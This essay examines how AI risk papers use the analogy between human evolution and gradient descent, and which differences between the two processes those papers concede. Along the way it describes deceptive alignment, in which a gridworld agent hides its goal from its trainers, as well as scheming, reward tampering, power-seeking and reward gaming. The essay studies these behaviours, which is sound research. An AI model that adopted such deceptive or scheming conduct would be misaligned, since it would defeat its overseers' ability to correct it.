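# Differences between evolution and gradient descent that AI risk papers themselves concede

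## The argument from human evolution and what it compares

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) use an analogy with human evolution to explain how a trained system could end up with goals its developers never intended. Natural selection favoured humans who spread their genes, yet people put most of their effort into other things, and many avoid having children. By analogy, an AI trained to score well at some task may come to pursue something other than that score. Many of the texts that use the analogy also acknowledge differences between evolution and AI training. Whether these concessions weaken the argument depends on what it compares and how much it claims.

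### Two processes that improve a score

Natural selection occurs when individuals differ in inherited traits that affect how many offspring they leave. Variants that lead to more offspring become more common. Biologists call the measure of this success fitness, which in its simplest form is the number of offspring an individual leaves to the next generation. Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives an example with moths. If 1% of the offspring of light-coloured moths survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, light moths have a fitness of 0.01 × 300 = 3. In a sooty city, a gene variant for dark colour hides its carriers from birds, and if it raises survival to 1.33%, their fitness is 4. The ratio of dark moths to light ones then grows by a factor of 4/3 each generation. If the two start in equal numbers, dark moths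 make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. Genes also spread when their carriers help relatives who carry the same genes, and *inclusive* genetic fitness counts this as well as direct reproduction.

Gradient descent similarly adjusts a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers choose a training objective, the score by which training selects parameter values. For a language model, it might be how well the network predicts the next word of a text. The parameters start out more or less random, so the predictions are poor. The algorithm calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces it. If θ is the list of parameters and L(θ) is the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient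 ∇L(θ) gives the slope of the error with respect to each parameter and η is a small number that scales the step. The algorithm repeats this many times until the error is low.

Evolution and gradient descent both keep changes that improve a score, and nobody writes a goal into the result of either process. Evolution favoured behaviour that led to offspring, whatever the organism was pursuing at the time, just as gradient descent keeps parameters that yield good outputs, whatever computation produces them.

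*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system has been optimised to do from what the system itself optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does not search for anything. The paper treats plants similarly, because they carry out heuristics that natural selection fixed in advance. A human brain also searches for actions that serve goals it represents, which makes it an inner optimizer, or "mesa-optimizer" in the paper's terms. A neural network could become one too, and its goal need not match the training objective, which the paper calls the base objective.

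In their toy example, an agent training in mazes gets 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in those mazes happens to be red. Giving 1 point for reaching something red would produce exactly the same scores, so training may produce either an agent that seeks doors or one that seeks red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the two agents go to different places. Reaching red things is a proxy goal, meaning a goal that went along with a high score during training but may not do so later.

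### The premises

With these terms the evolution argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured humans with high inclusive genetic fitness.
2. Humans do not pursue genetic fitness itself. They pursue food, sex, status and other things that went along with it among their ancestors.
3. When humans can have those things without the offspring, they often take them that way. Contraception is the standard example.
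4. AI training also selects by a score, and it does not set the goals of the trained system directly.
5. So a trained AI may pursue something other than its training objective, and this may become visible only when the AI has options that it lacked in training.

Contraception plays the same role in this argument as the blue doors. Before people could reliably have sex without pregnancy, someone who wanted sex and someone who wanted descendants would have behaved in much the same way for part of their lives. Once contraception was available, they would behave differently.

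The word "may" in the fifth step is important. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, though hostile to the argument, accepts that selecting things by some criterion can produce something with other goals. It objects to drawing any stronger conclusion from the human case, such as that AIs *will* not share the goals their developers train for.

### Wrong goals and sudden abilities

The same history also supports a second claim, which is easy to confuse with the first. Nate Soares (2022) makes both claims within a few paragraphs in *A central AI alignment problem*. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make advanced AI safe.

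The claim about goals is that selecting for a score does not produce a mind that wants the score. Soares notes that when humans became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not start eating and having sex for its sake. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. The claim about capabilities is that an AI may improve abruptly, as humans did. With machines, humans far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo weight, and they reached the moon without generations of selection against bad rocket engineers. Soares calls the two together the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities extend to domains far outside its training but the good behaviour that developers saw in training does not.

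Either claim could be true without the other. An AI might have the wrong goal but improve slowly enough for people to notice and intervene, or it might have the right goal and improve suddenly. Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* disputes only the capability claim. In evolution, each brain starts learning from scratch, goes through billions of learning steps for every step of selection, and then dies. Once culture let each generation build on what the last had learned, a jump in ability was bound to follow. Developers do not train AI systems this way, so Pope considers the human jump a very bad basis for predicting one in AI.

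Concessions about timescales and culture therefore bear mostly on the capability claim, and concessions about how training shapes a learner mostly on the goal claim. The two groups overlap somewhat, as contraception shows. In a passage that Sotala quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, says that humans broke with reproductive fitness when a great deal of technology arrived very quickly relative to the pace of selection, rather than earlier, when they took up farming. If so, human goals diverged from fitness partly because human abilities grew too fast for selection to correct the goals, and a concession about speed also bears on the goal claim.

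### Are humans a failure by evolution's measure?

Several critics reject the argument's premise that humans are a case of failure. Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, defines fitness as roughly the number of copies of a species' genes. By that measure, he puts humans more than four orders of magnitude above a typical great ape species. He adds that if intelligence regularly turned species away from reproduction, there should be remains of intelligent species that died out around the time they developed technology, and he knows of none.

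A defender, TekhneMakre, replied in the comments that Cannell had used the wrong measure, since selection raises a gene's share of the population regardless of the total. If a gene makes its carriers breed slightly more than their neighbours, but each copy makes the whole species breed slightly less, it will spread to every member even if the species goes extinct as a result. Another commenter objected that a gene's share can't be the right standard of success, because a gene that shrank a population from a million to ten, and reached all ten, would count as a complete success. Cannell thought the detail was irrelevant because humans do well on any reasonable measure.

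TekhneMakre seems to have the stronger case on the biology, at least for selection within a species. Sotala, himself a critic of the evolution argument, cites a textbook case in which some fruit bushes evolve trunks, shade out their neighbours and take over. The resulting population of trees bears less fruit and leaves fewer offspring than the bushes did, so selection has lowered average fitness. Shares of a gene pool also always add up to one, so particular genes and their carriers can score well or badly by that measure, but humanity as a whole cannot.

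When defenders of the argument look at individuals, they ask what people want and what they would do with more options. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *A lot of people want kids*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, observe that sperm banks have to pay donors, whereas a man intent on spreading his genes would pay the sperm bank. Few tyrants used their power to father thousands of children, and birth rates are falling. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written dialogue with Cannell, TekhneMakre asks whether a person would obviously have had more children if they had simply been trying to reproduce, and for many people the answer is yes.

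Cannell replies that some people do try very hard to reproduce. A few men have committed felonies to father children through sperm donation. He adds that the evolutionary result is the same whether an organism fails to reproduce because it died young or because it chose not to. That is true of evolution, but it does not answer the claim about goals, which is about what the organism is trying to do.

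Another explanation for the large human population is that technology is useful for almost any purpose, and people who built it for their own purposes ended up numerous. TekhneMakre argues that successes of this kind are little evidence of what humans want. The same objection applies to Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2023), which defines natural selection so broadly that it favours whatever continues to exist. By that standard, humanity looks surprisingly well aligned, since it might one day spread across galaxies. One commenter replied that humans unsurprisingly want to survive and spread through the galaxy, because doing so helps with nearly every goal. The commenter would feel much better about AI if developers only needed it to pursue something that was useful to it anyway.

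Thought experiments provide weaker evidence about what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with other molecular machinery and makes the child immune to every illness. They expect most parents to welcome it, which would show that parents care about children and not about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the good objection that selection favours heritable traits, whatever molecule carries them. An animal would not become fitter by carrying spare copies of its genome in each cell. Parents who pass on their traits through some other chemistry might then be doing what selection favoured. Every trait that selection has favoured was in fact carried by DNA, so the record fits both selection for DNA and selection for traits, and it is hard to see what could decide between them. The evidence from sperm banks and birth rates does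 not depend on the answer.

Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) gives a version of the argument that avoids the problem. Suppose someone offered to kill you and use your atoms to build a machine that spread your genes as effectively as those atoms could. A creature that wanted only genetic fitness would consider this nearly the best offer it could get, but hardly any human would.

Contraception is a less clear example than its popularity suggests. Sotala notes that people limited their families long before modern methods, by means including infanticide and neglect. Farmers, for whom children are an asset, have larger families than foragers, for whom children are a burden. He concludes that selection gave humans desires for sex, for having children and for looking after them, along with a way of weighing these against other things, and that people with contraceptives are still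 weighing them. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI would also keep pursuing what its training selected for, particularly if the criterion stayed fixed. In evolution the criterion changes. For example, selection favoured light moths, then dark ones when soot blackened their surroundings, then light ones again.

This weakens the claim that humans pursued fitness until condoms became available. But a defender can accept most of Sotala's history, because premise 2 describes desires that stay the same while their results drift away from fitness. The disagreement is over what counts as the thing selected for, since humans still act in line with it if it is a set of particular traits, but not if it is fitness.

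The second premise, that humans mostly do not aim at genetic fitness, holds up fairly well. How bad the result is for the selecting process is a separate question, and here Cannell has some force in pointing out that the mismatch has so far done little to reduce the human population. Defenders expect the decline to come later, with better technology, but Cannell calls it circular to count a predicted decline as evidence. TekhneMakre answers that people's present intentions are already evidence. Cannell also grants that his reassurance depends on a large population, which can do well by a measure that most of its members ignore, because their differences average out. This is no help if a single AI suddenly takes over the world, so the optimistic reading of human evolution depends on the capability claim being false. Soares asks readers to separate the claim that humans do not maximise fitness,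 which he thinks should be uncontroversial, from the claim that an AI which valued goodness only as much as humans value fitness would bring about a terrible future.

All of this concerns humans, and the argument still needs its fourth premise, that AI training resembles natural selection closely enough for the human case to carry over. On this premise, texts arguing for AI risk concede that gradient descent corrects every parameter separately, that evolution had to specify a brain through a much smaller genome, and that ancestral humans had no concept of genetic fitness to adopt as a goal. They also concede that AI developers can watch and correct a system while it learns, and that human evolution ran on very different timescales and came to involve cultural transmission.

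## How much weight the risk papers put on the analogy

Writers on AI risk use human evolution for at least four purposes, and the differences between evolution and AI training weaken some of these uses more than others.

Risk papers often use the analogy with evolution only to illustrate an unfamiliar idea, such as a system that was optimised for one thing but pursues another. They use humans because every reader knows the example. If it turns out to be a poor one, an author can replace it and keep the argument.

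Humans can also serve as a proof of possibility. If selection for fitness produced minds that pursue goals other than fitness, then selecting by a score can produce such minds, regardless of differences in speed or chemistry. But a single case does not show how often the same thing would happen elsewhere.

A writer who argues that an AI will probably turn out a certain way because humans did is making a stronger claim. Every difference between evolution and gradient descent that could have affected the outcome weakens that inference.

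A writer can also use evolution as a model of a mechanism, by explaining why evolution gave humans proxy goals and arguing that the same cause operates in AI training. Most differences between evolution and gradient descent don't affect this argument, but it fails if one of them means that the cause is absent from AI training.

### What the 2019 paper says about the analogy and how it uses it

Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training might produce an unintended inner optimizer, and that its goal might differ from the training objective. They call their work "still only speculative" and accept that neither problem matters if advanced systems are very unlikely to be inner optimizers.

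In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Hubinger et al. use human evolution early on as an example from outside machine learning of two objectives diverging. They warn in a footnote that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect the comparison to survive close examination. They describe it as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and they promise more careful arguments later. They also wanted to replace "optimization daemons", an older term for inner optimizers that came out of discussions of humans and evolution, because they thought the framework behind it could mislead and the word made the systems sound too human.

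The most important of the later arguments does not need evolution. It starts from the fact that training scores what a system does:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ is again the list of parameters, and π_θ is the system's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. O_base is the training objective, O_mesa is the system's own goal, E is an average over situations, and "argmax" picks whatever makes the expression after it largest. Training chooses the parameters whose policy scores best on O_base. The system's own goal appears only in the second expression, so training affects it only through behaviour. As with the red doors, goals that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score, a problem that "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls unidentifiability. The paper infers that most inner optimizers that score well will have the wrong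 goal, because many goals fit the training data and few of them also match the objective everywhere else.

In another of their examples, an agent earns reward when a lamp is lit. During training, the only way to light the lamp is to press a button, which always turns it on ten seconds later. An agent that wants to press buttons and one that wants light will both press the button as often as they can. The reward arrives with the light rather than the press, but a process that selects on behaviour alone cannot use this clue.

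The argument is weakest where it moves from "many wrong goals fit" to "most systems will have a wrong goal". That would follow if training were about equally likely to reach each goal that fits, but nobody has shown this. The paper gives two informal reasons why training might favour proxies. Proxies tend to be simpler to specify. Gradient descent also improves each part of a network given the state of the rest, so it will probably build the machinery for pursuing a proxy before the extra machinery for checking whether the proxy still serves the objective. Neither reason depends on evolution, though the paper uses the human case to explain the first.

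A separate argument concerns whether inner optimizers arise at all. Suppose an environment contains N situations that each require different behaviour, and training has P units of optimisation to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on building a system that does x units of searching for itself in each situation, and spread the remainder over all N. Each situation then receives

(P − f(x))/N + x.

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the system's own search matters more. If f(x) were x², the best choice of x would be N/2, as long as P was large enough to allow it. Varied environments therefore favour systems that search for themselves. The paper calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. It then gives the example of plants, which behave simply, and animals with nervous systems, which can work out what to do on the spot. The example only illustrates a result the paper has already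 derived, but the model is so simple that the example may well be part of what persuades readers.

The paper relies on evolution more in one place than the footnote suggests. A system that pursued the training objective itself would have to keep working out which actions served it. Training can save the system this effort by giving it proxies, which are goals that usually serve the objective and are easier to pursue. A child who dislikes pain, for example, doesn't have to infer that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later, as a child who cared only about genetic fitness would. The paper suggests that AI training could save effort in the same way wherever a proxy has a stable relationship with the objective, and that it would save more in more complex environments. Evolution serves here as a model of the mechanism, and although the reasoning doesn't depend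 on the human case, that case is its only worked example. Critics could also challenge the comparison, because early humans had no way to learn about genes from experience, and the paper says that machine learning seems to differ in this respect.

The paper's argument for its most alarming scenario, deceptive alignment, relies very little on the analogy with evolution. In this scenario, a system behaves as the training objective demands only as a means to a different goal. The paper illustrates this with an agent that runs five times on a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but it wants to reach corner B in as many runs as possible, and developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If it heads for B straight away, they change its goal and it reaches B once. If it goes to A twice, it keeps its goal and reaches B in the other three runs. An agent that knows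 all this and cares about later runs, as the example assumes, has a clear incentive to deceive, but the example doesn't show whether training would produce such an agent.

### Evolution as one example among several

Later reports drew larger conclusions about danger to humanity. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, argued that a suitable reward function is not enough to make an AI safe, because the AI's motivations may still diverge from it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, described Ngo's analysis as probably the closest to his own. He also cited it for the "second species argument", which holds that humans control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent, so humans should be careful about building something more intelligent than themselves.

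This argument also draws on human history, but it compares humans with other animals, not natural selection with AI training, so concessions about genomes and gradients hardly affect it. Carlsmith finds it suggestive but far from airtight for other reasons. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer the process that produced humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. That control may not be good enough, and in a footnote he calls analogies between evolution and machine learning "somewhat sobering" on this point. This remark on the analogy is the closest he comes to treating evolution as evidence of likelihood.

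Carlsmith's main argument has six premises. The first is that by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand how power works. The second is that they will have strong incentives to do so. The third is that systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do but still look attractive to deploy. The last three are that some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways with serious consequences, that this power-seeking will grow until humanity permanently loses control, and that the loss of control will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5%, and in May 2022 raised it to more than 10%.

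Carlsmith brings up evolution under his third premise, where he discusses methods that search for a high-scoring system without directly controlling its goals. Even there he attributes the example to others: "Some think of human evolution as an example." He then cites a simulation by Ackley and Littman, which he knew only from a book by Brian Christian. Trees sheltered the simulated agents from predators, and the agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved rather than leave them. The simulation shows that the effect does not require human brains or real DNA. But it still involves evolution, and there was little selection against the fault because agents past reproductive age could not have more offspring.

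Carlsmith's example for gradient descent is an AI trained on mazes in which a green arrow marks every exit. The AI may learn to look for arrows instead of exits. Carlsmith calls the frequency of such problems an open empirical question.

Carlsmith adds considerations that are mostly independent of evolution. A proxy may be simpler to learn than the true criterion, and it may give quicker feedback. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must take a long series of correct steps to finish a level, and agents do better if they are also rewarded for curiosity, meaning for encountering things they cannot predict. This shows that proxies can help with learning, although the designers supplied this proxy and training did not discover it. Many different goals could also lead an agent to behave well in training because good behaviour brings it power later. Carlsmith then gives some reasons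 for optimism. The agents that perform best might be the ones that care about the criterion for its own sake, and developers might search for situations that expose bad goals or learn to read goals from a network's internal states.

The rest of Carlsmith's case depends even less on evolution. He argues that power is useful for almost any objective, so an AI that plans well will tend to notice this. In reply to the objection that humans seek power only because of their evolutionary history, he says he is not inferring AI behaviour from human behaviour. He cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take control of blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith notes that nobody was trying to discourage this. He also describes an AI that was supposed to complete a boat race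 and earned reward for hitting green blocks along the way. It learned to drive in circles and hit the same blocks repeatedly. The fault lay in the reward, which favoured this behaviour, and such faults would be a danger even if training always instilled exactly the goal it scored.

### Evidence from trained agents

By 2022, the argument that AI could learn the wrong goals no longer had to rely on hypothetical examples. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) criticized most earlier arguments as abstract. They considered those that did discuss modern neural networks, including Ngo's own report and a 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra, very informal. They wanted to connect the arguments to published results. Their conclusion concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of cognitive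 tasks. They argue that AGI could learn goals that conflict with human interests, and seek power to achieve them, if developers train it much as they train current models and make no substantial effort to prevent this.

They predict which goals a system will learn with the rule of thumb that, other things equal, training is more likely to instil a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. They identify three ways a bad goal could meet this condition, any of which might be enough.

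- Developers may reward the wrong thing consistently. If human supervisors hold false beliefs and reward answers that agree with them, a system may learn to be convincing rather than truthful.
- The goal may concern the machinery of reward itself, for example making the number that a supervisor records as large as possible. This could happen even with a perfectly chosen reward, since tampering with the record always pays.
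- Some feature of the training tasks may happen to accompany reward. Many tasks require resources, so training could repeatedly reinforce a goal of acquiring them.

Evolution appears in a parenthesis under the last of these, where the authors compare acquiring resources with human goals that were correlated with genetic fitness, such as gaining social approval. They do not qualify the comparison there or in any of the paper's 26 endnotes. The comparison hardly needs qualifying, because the point about resources is complete without it.

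An earlier passage, on how goals broaden, relies a little more on human approval-seeking. Evolution and upbringing lead people to want the approval of those around them, and some go on to seek it from strangers across the world or from later generations. The authors suggest that an AI's goals might expand in the same way. Their evidence from AI is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then also followed instructions in French. This supports the claim that goals can extend beyond training, but it doesn't show that they extend in a harmful direction, since InstructGPT's developers would presumably have been pleased with the result.

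As an example of an agent learning the wrong goal, they cite an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. The agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. In training there were more boxes than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent still skilfully collected keys it could not use. An endnote describes another agent, from work by Shah and colleagues, that kept learning while it acted. It learned to chop down trees and felled them all before it could learn to leave some so that more would grow.

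These results make the human case less important as a proof of possibility. A critic can dismiss humans on the ground that evolution is not gradient descent, but cannot say this about a neural network that learned to hoard keys. However, people clearly represent goals and make plans to achieve them, and it is much less clear that a small network in a simple game does so. Ngo and colleagues say that the extent to which existing networks plan towards goals of their own is an important open question. The experiments show gradient descent producing the wrong behaviour, but only the human case shows capable planners with the wrong goals, and evolution produced those. Neither is an example of the outcome the paper warns about, in which gradient descent produces such planners.

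The experiments do not show how likely bad goals are, either. The paper concedes that training on a wider range of tasks would remove many accidental correlations, but predicts that some would remain. Its argument also relies on the other two sources of bad goals.

### An analogy that supports both sides

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets the analogy aside more explicitly than the other writers do. He defines scheming as performing well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, a more specific version of deceptive alignment. He estimates about a 25% chance that a goal-directed AI somewhat above human level, trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks, would be scheming to a substantial degree.

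He uses evolution as a loose analogy when he asks what gradient descent would do to an AI that already understands its own training but has a goal that does not quite earn the maximum reward. He imagines freezing human technology at its present level and letting natural selection continue for a very long time. The people who came to dominate might value genetic fitness for its own sake, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. Or they might spread their genes to gain power for some long-term project, which would be the human equivalent of scheming. Unlike most versions of the evolution argument, this one is about what selection would do to humans in the future.

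Carlsmith then lists reasons to distrust the comparison, including the effects of culture and the fact that evolution selects genomes rather than values. He says he has no clear conviction about which group would win, and he turns to what he calls "the actual argument, rather than the analogy". He still uses evolution in the pages that follow, to support both sides. In favour of scheming, he notes that people can easily turn modest, short-term values into ambitious long-term ones, and that groups with long-term aims might well dominate in the end. Against it, he notes that people already value things close to fitness, such as children and a flourishing family line, so selection might only need to strengthen those values. Carlsmith treats the analogy as an aid to thinking and not as strong evidence, which is reasonable because it supports either answer so easily.

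His actual argument is that if performing well in training is a good way to gain power, a very wide variety of goals would motivate an AI to do it. The goals that produce good performance for other reasons are much more specific. For example, an AI might want gold coins within an episode, which is roughly the period over which training pushes it to do well. Removing that time limit gives the AI a reason to protect its future influence, and so to perform well in training now. A small change might therefore be enough to turn it into a schemer.

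Carlsmith sees several weaknesses in this argument. Gradient descent moves in small steps that each have to increase reward, and it is unclear that a system halfway to scheming would score better than one that had not started. Training will also already have pushed the AI towards the intended goal. If it has learned to want round gold things, correcting this to gold coins may be as easy as removing the goal's time limit. Schemers have to spend effort on strategy that other systems can spend on the task. Scheming also might not protect an AI's goals, since training might keep changing them anyway. He also warns that arguments from the sheer number of bad goals can neglect how strongly training selects among them, a weakness shared by the 2019 paper's argument from unidentifiability. None of these considerations, for or against, depends on the analogy with evolution.

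### Human kindness as a product of evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on the human case. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), a supplement to the fourth chapter of their book, they think AIs would not come to care about friendship and honesty as many people do, largely because of how people came to care about them. In their account, our ancestors had to look like good friends to survive, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve this. Gradient descent can produce far more complicated solutions, so they see no reason for it to settle on the same one.

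One argument uses evolution as a model of a mechanism, but in reverse: the cause that made people kind is missing from AI training, so AIs should lack kindness too. Its proponents add that if evolution ran again from about the level of jellyfish, it would almost certainly not produce human values a second time. Most existing species lack those values; lions, for instance, routinely kill cubs that are not their own.

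The argument depends on a causal explanation of friendship that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves regard as incomplete. They say that biologists are still exploring various guesses and have probably missed at least one vital factor. If so, it is hard to be sure that AI training lacks the missing factor. Yudkowsky and Soares instead conclude that nobody can expect to reproduce a result by luck without knowing the recipe. This is a reasonable warning against relying on human-like kindness, but it is weaker as a prediction that such kindness will not appear.

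The risk papers also make an argument that does not depend on claims about evolution. Developers train language models to predict what people write, and a system can predict behaviour without sharing the motives behind it, just as a sober person can predict what a drunk person will say. A model that writes warmly about loyalty may therefore not be loyal. This removes one reason for confidence in AI, but it does not show that the model's motives are bad.

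In a note in their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares also caution against generic biological analogies, such as ranking the language models of early 2023 with insects, lizards or small mammals. They consider such comparisons a stretch because gradient descent differs so much from natural selection, and they recommend care even with narrow analogies. But they hold that the two processes have much in common, since each blindly adjusts inner parameters to produce a required outward behaviour.

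The risk papers rely on both the similarities and the differences between evolution and gradient descent, because they draw two conclusions from human history. Greater similarity between the two processes strengthens the inference that an AI will not pursue its training objective, just as humans do not pursue fitness, while greater difference strengthens the inference that an AI will not be kind in the way humans can be. Yudkowsky and Soares rank one difference as the most important, which is that gradient descent can learn far more patterns than a genome can hold. This difference could therefore weaken the first inference and strengthen the second.

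## Gradient descent corrects every parameter separately

Gradient descent assigns credit to every parameter of a network, working out how much each one contributed to success or failure, while natural selection responds only to how whole organisms fare. Hubinger and colleagues concede this difference when they write that deep learning selects the values of individual parameters, whereas evolution selects DNA, which shapes the brain indirectly. Yudkowsky and Soares concede it too in their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, where they write that for every batch of text, gradient descent calculates how much better or worse the predictions would have been if each of billions or trillions of parameters had been slightly different.

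Yudkowsky and Soares use the difference to argue that AIs will not acquire human kindness. A critic of the evolution argument can use it to argue that humans may have ended up with the wrong goals because selection was too crude to give them the right ones, and that a method that corrects every parameter might do better. Whether that is plausible depends on what the corrections respond to.

### How backpropagation works

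The backpropagation algorithm calculates the corrections in two passes. The forward pass computes the network's output and error for an input, and the backward pass goes through the same calculations in reverse.

Suppose a network has only two parameters, a and b. It multiplies its input x by a to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by b to get its output y. If x = 2, a = 3 and b = 0.5, the forward pass gives h = 6 and y = 3. If the correct output is 1 and the error L is the squared difference between the two outputs, then L = (3 − 1)² = 4.

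The backward pass starts with the slope of the error with respect to the output, which is 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Because y = b × h, the slope for b is 4 × 6 = 24 and the slope for h is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Because h = a × x, the slope for a is 2 × 2 = 4. Raising b by 0.01 would increase the error by about 0.24, and raising a by the same amount would increase it by about 0.04. Gradient descent therefore lowers both parameters, but lowers b six times as much as a.

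The algorithm calculates the slope for h once and can reuse it for every parameter that feeds into h, so the backward pass of a large network takes only about twice as much computation as the forward pass, however many parameters there are. A developer without backpropagation could change one parameter at a time and rerun the network, but a model with a billion parameters would then need a billion extra runs for every step.

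The slopes are exact for the examples in the batch but only estimate the slopes over all the data. They also cover only the parameters that the network's designers provided. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that natural selection sometimes finds deeper tricks because it can try entirely different ways of building an organism, while gradient descent adjusts the parameters within a fixed structure.

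### Learning from the score alone

Natural selection has nothing like a backward pass. An animal that carries one helpful gene variant and one harmful one lives or dies with both. Selection can separate them only statistically, over many animals, some of which carry only one of the two. Sexual reproduction helps by shuffling variants into new combinations.

Evolution strategies, a family of algorithms that dates from the 1960s, also learn from overall scores. A modern version starts with a network's parameters θ and makes N copies, each with a random change to every parameter. Copy number i has parameters θ + σε_i, where ε_i is a list of random numbers and σ sets their scale. The algorithm runs each copy, records its reward, and expresses the reward as Z_i, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all the copies. It then updates the original:

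θ ← θ + (α/N) Σ Z_i ε_i

Here α sets the step size. Without calculating any derivatives, the algorithm moves the parameters towards the changes made to copies that did better than average and away from those made to copies that did worse.

One way to judge the result is by the cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A single random direction among d parameters has a typical cosine of about 1/√d, or about 0.03 for 1,000 parameters. Averaging over many trials improves on this. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, analyse the simple case in which reward changes linearly with the parameters. The expected movement along the gradient is α regardless of the number of copies, while the movement in irrelevant directions is about α√((d − 1)/N). The cosine is therefore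 roughly

1/√(1 + (d − 1)/N).

With 1,000 parameters, the cosine between the estimated direction and the true gradient is about 0.17 after 30 trials, 0.7 after 1,000, and 0.95 after 10,000. Backpropagation computes the exact direction from one forward and one backward pass.

Defenders of the evolution analogy can reply that the two methods move a network in the same direction and differ only in how much noise they add. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*. They consider training that randomly mutates a network's parameters and accepts or rejects each mutation. As the mutations become very small, this becomes equivalent to gradient descent with random noise. Roughly, a tiny mutation changes the loss only to the extent that it moves along the gradient. Movement in other directions does not affect whether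 the mutation is accepted, so it tends to cancel out over many mutations.

The proof is about mutating a network's weights against a fixed loss. Human evolution mutated genes, which determine the brain's connections only indirectly, and what counted as fit changed with the climate and rivals' behavior. DNA also changes in whole units, so mutations cannot become arbitrarily small. And a method that moves in the right direction only on average may need far more trials than a species gets. The result is a good reason to treat evolution and gradient descent as local search, which makes small improvements to what is already there. Hubinger and colleagues also put gradient descent and genetic algorithms in this category. But the result is little evidence that the evolution of the human brain resembled the training of a network in other ways.

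### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, successfully fine-tuned large language models of up to eight billion parameters using 30 trials per step. The formula above suggests this should not work, since it gives a cosine below 0.0001 for seven billion parameters and 30 trials. Earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more trials per step for networks with at most a few million parameters.

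Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Evolution strategies raised the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter model from 31.2% to 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the best result from gradient-based reinforcement learning. This advantage is disputed. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found evolution strategies within three to four percentage points of the gradient-based method GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), and suggested that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation might explain the discrepancy. Both groups still found that evolution strategies work, even though they are cruder than gradient-based methods.

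According to Dailey and colleagues, an update that moves a seven-billion-parameter model one unit in the useful direction also moves it about 15,000 units in irrelevant ones. Most of that movement does little harm, because the reward hardly changes in most directions. Using more copies of the model reduces the irrelevant movement, but this helps little once the movement does little harm. In their tests on small Sudoku puzzles, the improvement per step levelled off at about 30 copies.

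The researchers also found that for long stretches of training, nearly every altered copy performed worse than the original, yet the original kept improving. The promising direction could still be inferred from the copies that did least badly, and averaging removed much of the damage. In another run, they used only the best copy's change at each step, scaled down to the size of a normal update. The model still improved, but considerably less than with the weighted average.

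Using only the best copy is closer to natural selection, but it still has an advantage, since an organism has to live with its mutations at full size. Natural selection also cannot average the changes in high-scoring copies with the reverse of the changes in low-scoring ones, as evolution strategies in effect do. The experiments therefore show that training on overall scores can work in a space of billions of dimensions, but natural selection would probably do worse than they suggest.

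Other researchers have reduced the computation this method needs. EGGROLL, introduced by Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, replaces the full set of random changes with products of much smaller random matrices. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) prove that EGGROLL's average update equals the exact gradient when the objective is quadratic. Their variant needs one evaluation per random direction instead of two. With equal running time, it did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 comparisons on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly worse in none.

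### Credit when one reward covers a whole episode

The concession fits best when a model learns to predict text, because training scores every prediction. In reinforcement learning, a single reward may cover a whole game, a long answer or many hours of work by an AI agent.

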